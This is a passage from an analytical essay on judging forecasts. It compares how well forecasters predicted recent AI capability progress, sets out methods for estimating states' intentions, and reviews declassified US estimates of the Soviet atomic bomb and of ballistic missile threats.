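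Some of the individual grades are also open to argument. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's time horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the forecasters had published by mistake. The 0.66 figure is the fair grade for the forecast that the public saw, though the 1.04 figure is more informative about the model.

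Uplift got the lowest grade, 17%, mainly because the starting estimate was too high, according to a comment by one of the scenario's authors on the blog Second Thoughts. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, before METR published evidence that AI tools were slowing some of them down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had clearly grown during the year, so the grade is a poor measure of how fast it grew.

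By July new data had raised the overall pace to around 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. It had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had begun to grade public and internal uplift separately. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress. The group should have graded both the old list and the new one.

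The largest error in August was in the forecast of public awareness of AI. The group's chosen survey showed no rise in concern, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so the group wondered whether it had picked a bad measure. A reader objected that people who write about AI mostly meet others who care about it. One author agreed that readers should trust the survey over the group's impressions, but also suggested that public awareness perhaps never belonged in a measure of AI progress, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That argument is good, but it would have been more convincing if made before the prediction failed.

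The main weakness of grading your own forecasts is the discretion it gives you. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and admitted their misses. For example, they had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was two months at most. However, they chose the measures, estimated some of the outcomes themselves, and decided what to drop after seeing the results. Graders can limit this discretion by committing themselves in advance. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

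The pace also measures progress against only one scenario, which followed the authors' modal year, 2027. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028. Reaching that level in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 would take 39 months from publication instead of 27, which is 69% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies 36%. A measured pace of 70–90% was therefore close to Kokotajlo's median or somewhat faster, and at least about twice as fast as Lifland's. This comparison assumes a steady pace and covers only the first 16 months, but it checks the forecasters' own medians against what happened.

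### Who was too slow

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public, as well as his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, used questions like these:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
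| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

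Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

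Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. That is a good record for short predictions, but it leaves a wide range for longer ones. If the same ratio held, something a chief executive expected in two years would take two to six years.

Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, even though going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

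The timing of the comparison exaggerates the pattern. By October 2026, AI had already beaten some forecasts for the end of the year, so those were certainly too low. Forecasts it hadn't yet reached could still come true, so graders couldn't identify any definite overestimates among those questions. Todd's median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies may turn out to be an overestimate. Longer deadlines make this problem worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This has already happened, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. If AI had made no progress on these problems, nobody could have scored the forecast for another 14 years.

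This bias can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% against a forecast of 32%. But "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who took an online survey, half of whom expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

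They did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue included the actual figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Cotra, who came third, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

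### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

The institute's 2022 tournament is a useful check because it covered more than AI. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

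| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Maths Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look better here because they expected more progress in technology. They also expected more progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

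Individual members of both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit such formulas. Even so, anyone who grades AI forecasts should compare them with an extended trend, because a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing to simple extrapolation.

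The institute's newer panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

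Because the tournament's longest questions run to 2100, the institute also tried a substitute for accuracy by asking people to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who predicted them worst. This might mean that people who understand their opponents see less risk, but the test can't distinguish understanding from holding a typical view. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is typical will guess the group's answers well. The results therefore shouldn't be used to decide whom to trust.

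### How much a good grade shows

The tournament's four AI results seem to be strong evidence for the experts. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. Someone who started with even odds between the two groups would now favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1.

But the four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in AI models contributed to all of them. If they amount to a single observation, a fairer figure is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is about 3 to 1.

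There is a formula for the cases in between. If any two forecast errors have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 give about as much information as 1.2 independent questions, and 100 such benchmarks would give only as much as 1.25. Epoch AI found that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of computer use, were quite correlated with those on the survey's other three benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks to a scorecard therefore gives the reader little extra information, though it makes the scorecard look more thorough.

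Grading forecasts over more years helps more than grading them on more benchmarks, because each year brings partly new causes. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in a contest that began in 2021, in its follow-up, and again in the institute's tournament. These errors are a good reason to raise a typical forecaster's benchmark predictions, but not to trust one profession over another. In the tournament, forecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that the experts were further off in the earlier contests. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks in 2028 and the experts expected them in 2030.

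The direction of the errors also depends on what is being forecast. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark results but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In 2025, revenue was the measure that forecasters badly underestimated.

The link to distant milestones is weaker still. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). One reason for the weak link is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, an AI entrepreneur who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree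 about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so benchmark results alone will not settle their argument.

Forecasters might also be less skilled at some types of question than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that such systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when an institute tested them about a year earlier. Humans may not share this weakness, but dated AI forecasts are often conditional, so a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence of skill at making them.

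Readers should therefore trust a forecaster who scores well on one-year benchmark questions more about next year's benchmarks, but only a little more about the date of an AC. To learn more about that date, graders need questions that resolve early and on which rival forecasters disagree. Lifland and Erdil, for example, could forecast how much AI will speed up a company's engineers at the end of 2027, as measured by an outside evaluator. Both would state a full range, and they would agree beforehand on the evaluator, the scoring rule and the trend to beat.

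## How estimates of intentions are made

People who judge intentions often never learn whether they were right, whereas someone grading a forecast about the Automated Coder (AC) will eventually find out whether an AC exists. Suppose a government concludes that its neighbour plans to attack and reinforces the border, and no attack comes. The reinforcements may have deterred the neighbour, or the neighbour may never have planned to attack.

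### Goals, plans and decisions

The question behind an intent estimate is as easy to leave vague as the milestone in a capability forecast. "What does China intend to do about Taiwan?" could refer to a goal, a plan or a future decision. China's leaders openly state the goal of bringing the island under their control. US agencies were estimating a plan when they judged in 2026 that these leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027. The leaders may not have decided yet whether they would order an invasion if Taiwan declared independence.

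A correct estimate of a plan can still mislead someone who needs to know about the decision. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a government has no plan to attack its neighbour in the next two years. Suppose also that governments with such a plan carry it out 40% of the time, and that 3% of governments without one form a plan and attack anyway. The chance of an attack is:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%

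The figures are invented, but they show that plans nobody has made yet can account for a large part of the risk, here two-fifths. A spy who read every document in the defence ministry and found no plan would still have to report a 3% chance of attack.

An estimate of intent is often a category instead of a probability. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sorts judgments of a state's intentions into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, a status quo state wants to keep what it has, and an opportunistic state would like more but won't pursue it when it expects heavy losses. As long as it expects them, an opportunistic state behaves much like a status quo state, so years of peace don't show which of the two it is.

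### Secrets and mysteries

In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), the political scientist and former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council told a government commission that the unknowns about an adversary include both secrets and mysteries. A secret is something that somebody knows and a spy could steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile. A mystery is something that even the people being spied on don't know. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later.

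It is tempting to treat capabilities as secrets and intentions as mysteries, but each can be either:

| | Secret: somebody knows | Mystery: nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a lab's unreleased model can do today | Whether any lab will have an AC by 2029 |
| Intent | The date in a signed order to attack | How a leader will respond to a crisis that hasn't happened |

The mysteries in the right-hand column differ in how they get resolved. Whether an AC exists by 2029 depends partly on spending, but also on how well certain methods work, which nobody can choose. Progress towards an AC is gradual enough to measure, whereas a leader can make a decision in a minute and reverse it the next day.

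Nye thought that mysteries had made up a growing share of officials' questions since the end of the Cold War, and that the evidence on them came largely from open sources. Nye suggested that 90% of the useful material might be clandestine for North Korea, but only 10% for economic questions. Nye also wanted several agencies to work on the same mystery. In about eight cases out of ten, State Department analysts were more optimistic than the CIA, and the Pentagon's were more pessimistic. Nye attributed this to the people the analysts worked with, since diplomats look for any chance of a settlement and generals have to prepare for the worst. A reader who sees only one agency's estimate should allow for its usual leaning.

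### What makes evidence of intent believable

Analysts judge an actor's intentions from its statements, its actions that put it at some disadvantage, its past behavior and, occasionally, its stolen or intercepted plans. Bayes' rule applies here as it does to capability forecasts. The analyst has to estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the actor were peaceful than if it were hostile.

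A government planning an attack will promise peace as readily as any other, because it loses nothing by doing so. Scholars call such promises cheap talk and put more weight on costly signals, such as spending money that a state can't recover or accepting limits on its own future choices. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that a signal has to be costly for a state that is lying but need not be for an honest one.

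Suppose a peaceful state would admit weapons inspectors 60% of the time and a hostile one 15% of the time. Admitting them multiplies the odds that the state is peaceful by four, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. Now suppose the state is weak but growing quickly. If it is hostile, it has a good reason to behave well until it is stronger, so it might admit inspectors 50% of the time. Admitting them then raises the probability that it is peaceful only from 50% to about 55%. Yoder argues that, partly for this reason, states find it harder to show peaceful intentions than willingness to fight. Another reason Yoder gives is that cooperative gestures such as disarming can leave even a peaceful state exposed, so it may hold back and look like a hostile one.

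Words can still be informative if the speaker had little to gain by lying. In 1934 Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office, urged his colleagues to listen to what the Germans were saying in speeches, broadcasts and books. He was right to take these aggressive statements seriously, because they risked provoking opposition. Hitler's private assurances to British leaders, which bought him time, were false. But hostile statements aren't always sincere either, because a state bargaining over territory may exaggerate how much it wants the land.

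Some private assurances are true. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him, and the withdrawal began the following spring. In *Diplomacy*, the subject of *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Holmes and colleagues, 2019), Robert Trager argues more generally that private diplomatic talk conveys information.

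Past behaviour is the closest thing to a trend for estimating intentions, and extrapolating from it has a mixed record. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and took Austria and then the Sudetenland in 1938, and those who expected him to go further were right. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, mostly in a minor way, but anyone who extended that record to 1988 would have failed to predict the withdrawal from Afghanistan, because Mikhail Gorbachev had since come to power and changed the policy. Trends in benchmark scores can also change, but a new leader can't reverse them by choosing a different policy.

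Even stolen plans, which seem to offer the most direct evidence of intent, can mislead, because armies draw up plans for wars they never fight and an adversary can plant a false one. Leaders may also disbelieve a true report. Over the winter of 1938–39, British intelligence reported that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the west. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, found the reports impossible to ignore because they agreed with one another, but Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, preferred the reassurances from his ambassador in Berlin.

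### How leaders and intelligence services judged three adversaries

Yarhi-Milo studied which of these kinds of evidence people use. She looked at American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and at British views of Nazi Germany. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. In each case she checked whether judgments of the adversary's intentions changed when its forces or behaviour did, and what evidence people gave for those judgments.

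President Carter's advisers drew different conclusions about Soviet intentions from the same events. Soviet support for Ethiopia in 1978 helped convince Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that the Soviet Union was following a larger plan to expand. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was taking opportunities as they arose. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and didn't mention Soviet military strength. Carter stayed closer to Vance's view until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet ultimate goals more than anything else since he took office. Six months earlier he had met Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and had thought they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance thought the main motive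 for the invasion was defensive.

Reagan's opinion moved in the other direction. He and Shultz responded to steps that required sacrifice, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposal for competitive elections. But Reagan also repeatedly cited the impression Gorbachev had made on him at their four summits. He was also impressed that some people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev were allowed to leave the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, dismissed all of this and still hadn't changed his mind years after leaving office.

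Chamberlain relied on personal impressions too, with much worse results. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler assured him that he would leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone, but invaded it six months later.

The intelligence services mostly judged intentions by looking at weapons. In the late 1970s, the American agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected Soviet foreign policy to be more aggressive. In the 1980s the agencies treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics, and they didn't revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did. Britain's military chiefs expected Germany to avoid a war until its forces were ready. In April 1938 they estimated that the forces would not be ready before January 1942, 28 months after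 the war began.

Yarhi-Milo explains the difference by the kind of information that leaders and intelligence agencies each find easiest to use. Leaders remember a face and a tone of voice better than a table of missile numbers. Agencies have large staffs who count missiles, and armies are hard to hide. George Tenet, a former CIA director, said that intelligence services find it much easier to count heads than to work out what people are thinking. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. The experts also sometimes defer to leaders. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, said that when he briefed Carter, he kept in mind that the president had met Brezhnev and he himself had not.

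Inferring intent from weapons can also be circular. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst who assumes that a state is hostile will expect it to build more missiles, and the larger forecast then looks like evidence of hostility, even though it came from that assumption.

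Her study can't show which method is more accurate, because she deliberately didn't ask who had been right. Answering that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders really believed. All three cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships. In Britain, political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, so the military chiefs may have concentrated on weapons simply because weapons were their job. But the pattern is consistent enough that anyone reading an estimate of intent should check whether it rests on a meeting or on a count of weapons, since neither is direct evidence of a plan.

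### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks better methods wouldn't have helped these governments much. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He summarised the argument for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

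He uses "intentions" to mean plans about the threat or use of force, which a handful of people know and want to keep secret. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, all of which he thinks is weak. A state that only wants security may seek it by destroying its rivals. Great powers seldom disarm far enough to prove they are peaceful, and governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. Aggressors pretend to be peaceful, and other states sometimes feign aggression to deter attack. Even a government that was certain of a rival's present plans would not know what the next leader would want.

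In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in the same journal. Three of these critics had already written about how states learn one another's intentions. Charles Glaser had argued that a state's military build-up can convince a rival that the state is more dangerous than it had seemed. Andrew Kydd had studied how states build trust through costly cooperation. Mark Haas had found that most American leaders didn't believe Gorbachev was committed to liberal reform until he proposed major democratic institutions.

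*Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's later book, rejects the argument that clues too weak to rely on singly can be convincing together. The arithmetic supports that argument when the clues are independent. If five such clues are each 1.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, together they multiply the odds of peace by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which turns an even chance into 88%. But a hostile government that is staging one reassuring clue is probably staging the others too. If all five come from the same deception, they are worth little more than one clue, which would raise the chance only to 60%. An analyst should therefore look for clues that no single office controls, such as a treaty vote in an independent parliament and a defector's account.

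*Intentions in Great Power Politics* also claims that the United States and the Soviet Union remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions from 1985 to 1990. This seems to conflict with Yarhi-Milo's account of Reagan, who was willing to say in 1988 that the Cold War was over. But Weinberger and the intelligence agencies were unconvinced, and Reagan's confidence rested partly on the kind of impression that had misled Chamberlain. Rosato has a good case that such confidence was hard to justify.

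Rosato is wrong to make confidence the standard, because governments rarely need it. A leader who raises the chance that a rival is peaceful from 50% to 80% is still far from certain but has good reason to change defence spending and start talks. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is "virtually inevitable" if China keeps rising. This is a confident forecast of what two governments will decide over several decades, and his own argument is a reason to distrust such forecasts. He can reply that uncertainty pushes any government to arm, whatever it wants, which may be true, but how far a government arms depends on how uncertain it is, and evidence can reduce uncertainty without removing it. Yoder's position, that reassurance is difficult but possible, fits the Soviet case better.

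### Is capability easier to know than intent?

Estimates of capability haven't been reliable enough to support the common claim that an analyst can know what a rival is able to do but not what it wants. In 2002 American agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons, even though the existence of those weapons was a matter of physical fact. In 2026 Anthropic had private figures showing that its progress had nearly doubled in speed, months before METR's report surprised the AI Futures Project.

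Future capability also depends on decisions. Nye pointed out that an estimate that Iran would need ten years to build a nuclear weapon assumed it would rely on its own resources. He added that the collapse of the Soviet Union might let Iran buy material and expertise instead.

Some intentions are public. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was bringing back conscription, so nobody had to guess whether it wanted a large army. A parliament that votes money for ten submarines has published a plan, and outsiders can check at the shipyard whether the navy is following it. Such an intention is likely to last if many people would have to agree to change it and changing it would be expensive. Hitler could break a private promise whenever he liked, but a government that cancels submarines usually needs another vote and has to compensate the builders.

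Capability forecasters can measure an ability every few months, see how far earlier forecasts missed, and use the size of those errors to set a range for new forecasts. People who estimate intent usually can't do this, even with better spying, because leaders seldom face the same decision enough times.

Publishing an intent estimate can also change the decision it concerns. If a government announces that its neighbour will attack, and mobilises, the neighbour may back down, or it may feel threatened and attack first. Yoder describes how states with compatible goals can come into conflict through misplaced distrust. In such cases, a mistaken estimate helps cause the predicted hostility. A published AI forecast can bring a milestone closer by attracting investment, but it can't make a training method work.

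Intent estimates are also harder to grade. O'Mahoney points out in *Why Did They Do That?* that people can't observe anyone else's reasons as they perceive their own. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. A dated forecast is much easier to grade. Yeltsin was still president in January 1997, so a grader could have scored anyone who had given a probability of that a year earlier. An analyst who judges a state's goals should therefore also give the probability of a particular decision by a particular date.

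Naming in advance an act that would change the estimate also helps, as long as the act is likely to come early enough to be useful. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on a 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Hitler did not renounce the agreement until April 1939, six weeks after German troops had entered Prague.

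## Nuclear and missile estimates that mixed capability with intent

To predict when a rival will have a nuclear weapon, a government has to estimate how long the work takes and how hard the rival will try. Intelligence agencies have often given a single date that covers both. Declassified American estimates of the Soviet bomb, of long-range missiles and of Iran's nuclear programme show how analysts arrived at such dates and how readers misunderstood some of them.

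### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA in 1947, was responsible for judging when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how its dates changed:

| Date of judgment | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | none given | between 1950 and 1953 |
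| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | "almost certain" not before 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. That was ten months before the earliest date ORE thought possible and nearly four years before the most probable one. ORE repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. Burr (2009) attributes this to how little ORE's analysts had to do with scientific intelligence.

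The analysts attached no confidence level to their dates, though in 1946 they warned that such a long forecast was "at best educated guesswork". The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent the July 1948 judgment to Truman in a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). He called mid-1950 only "remotely possible" and noted that the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission all agreed. Northrup and Rock, in an official account of how the United States detected the test, quote a military intelligence chief who objected to the December 1947 version because such an optimistic finding would lull people into a false sense of security. The finding was too optimistic, but he was objecting to its effect on readers and gave the analysts no new evidence.

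ORE based its earliest dates on how long the American program had taken. In June 1947 it believed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, in July 1945. As a worst case, ORE assumed that the Soviet Union would take the same time from June 1947, which put its first test in January 1950.

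The later dates depended mostly on uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1–2%. Western governments had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. ORE concluded that these shortages would probably delay the Soviet bomb until 1953.

ORE had evidence against its estimate. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was shipping out 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The entire United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. Shipping records later showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium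 metal a month, which would have used up its estimated reserves in less than four years. ORE decided that the reserves could not support so large a programme and left its forecast dates unchanged.

The analysts should have doubted the reserves figure instead. It came from prewar geological surveys, and the analysts knew that the Soviet Union had been looking for more uranium since then. By 1946 it was mining deposits in the Urals that Western agencies had no direct evidence of. In July 1948 ORE raised its estimate of the reserves, and therefore the number of bombs it expected the Soviet Union to build by 1955. But it kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. That date should have become earlier if a uranium shortage was what was delaying the bomb.

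The last estimate before the test also rested on incomplete evidence. According to a State Department note of July 1949, the agencies had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use, but had not heard even a rumour of the pure graphite that other reactors need. Using only heavy-water reactors, the Soviet Union could not have had a bomb before mid-1951. The agencies kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they couldn't rule out graphite and had signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did come from a graphite reactor.

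Spying helped the Soviet Union too. Burr says it saved a year or two, but subtracting two years from the mid-1953 estimate still gives mid-1951, so spying doesn't explain the whole error. Soviet scientists also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts consistently, and correctly, judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury thinks this may have made the bomb seem less urgent.

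Other forecasters also missed the date. In April 1947 General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb, and Naval Intelligence thought 1952 was the earliest possible year (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, 1996). Britain's intelligence chiefs came closer with January 1951, but they too based their estimate mainly on the shortage of uranium.

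In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong about the Soviet bomb by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, a date he had described to Truman as remotely possible. Senator Eugene Millikin's description, a "very bad mis-estimate", was fairer because the agencies had told officials to expect the bomb in 1953. A forecaster who publishes both an earliest and a most probable date should say beforehand which one is the forecast.

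### Missiles that states could build

In November 1995, American agencies judged that over the next 15 years no country other than the declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Because this was a judgment about what would happen, it covered both what governments were likely to do and what their engineers could build.

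Supporters of missile defence attacked the estimate. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment*, argued that the Clinton administration seemed to have framed the question to get a reassuring answer. Leaving out Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea than the other states are, did make the answer more reassuring. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led a review of the estimate and, according to PBS, found no breach of the integrity of the process.

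Congress also set up the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, and asked it a broader question, about the "nature and magnitude" of the threat. In July 1998 its nine members concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. They gave no probability that any of the three countries would make that decision.

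The five years are a lead time, and they don't contradict the 1995 estimate. A country that made its decision in 2006 would have its missile in 2011. But a reader who assumed that North Korea had already decided would expect the missile by 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* criticises the Commission for encouraging this reading, because its report also described North Korea and Iran as "even now pursuing" missiles that could threaten the United States directly. In *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, Keeny (1998) complained that supporters of immediate missile defence were treating the report as proof of a clear and present danger.

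Six weeks after the Commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but the launch made the Commission look far-sighted. In September 1999 the agencies published a new estimate, running to 2015, that gave separate judgments of what countries could do and what they were likely to do:

| | 1995 estimate | Rumsfeld Commission | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
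| Territory | 48 contiguous states and Canada | the United States | any part of the United States |
| Wording | what will happen | what a state could do after a decision | both "could" and "likely" |
| Date | no new threat before 2010 | about five years after a decision, or ten for Iraq | by 2015, most likely from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq |

Much of the apparent change between estimates came from changes in the questions they addressed. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2000 that the new estimate counted missiles able to reach only the remotest parts of Alaska. It also dated a missile from its first flight test instead of its deployment, which he thought brought the threat forward by about five years.

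In the judgments on Iran, changing "likely" to "could" moved the estimated date of an intercontinental missile test by about a decade, although the engineers and the evidence were the same. The agencies wrote that Iran could test such a missile within a few years if it used a North Korean design. They disagreed about what was likely. Some analysts thought Iran would probably test one before 2010, and others gave it less than an even chance of doing so by 2015.

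Some of the agencies' own analysts objected to the prominence of "could" in the 1999 estimate, because it made implausible developments look more credible than they were. A country could do many things that would be expensive, dangerous or pointless. Most analysts expected North Korea to test a larger missile, the Taepo Dong-2, before the end of 1999 unless it held back for political reasons. Soon after the estimate appeared, in September 1999, North Korea suspended long-range tests during talks with the United States, and it didn't resume them until 2006.

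Rumsfeld replied that the United States had to assume it might get no warning. If a rival needs five years to build a missile and can hide its decision for three of them, the other side has only two years to respond, and a missile defence takes much longer to build. This is a good argument for finding out the shortest time a rival would need to build a missile, but it doesn't show how likely the rival is to build one that quickly.

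Judged by later tests, the 1995 estimate was the better forecast. By the end of 2010, no new country had successfully tested a missile that could reach the contiguous United States. North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 failed within a minute in 2006, and rockets based on it failed in 2009 and April 2012 before one put a satellite into orbit that December. North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 19 years after the Commission's report and two years after the period the 1999 estimate covered. Iran had not tested one by 2015 either.

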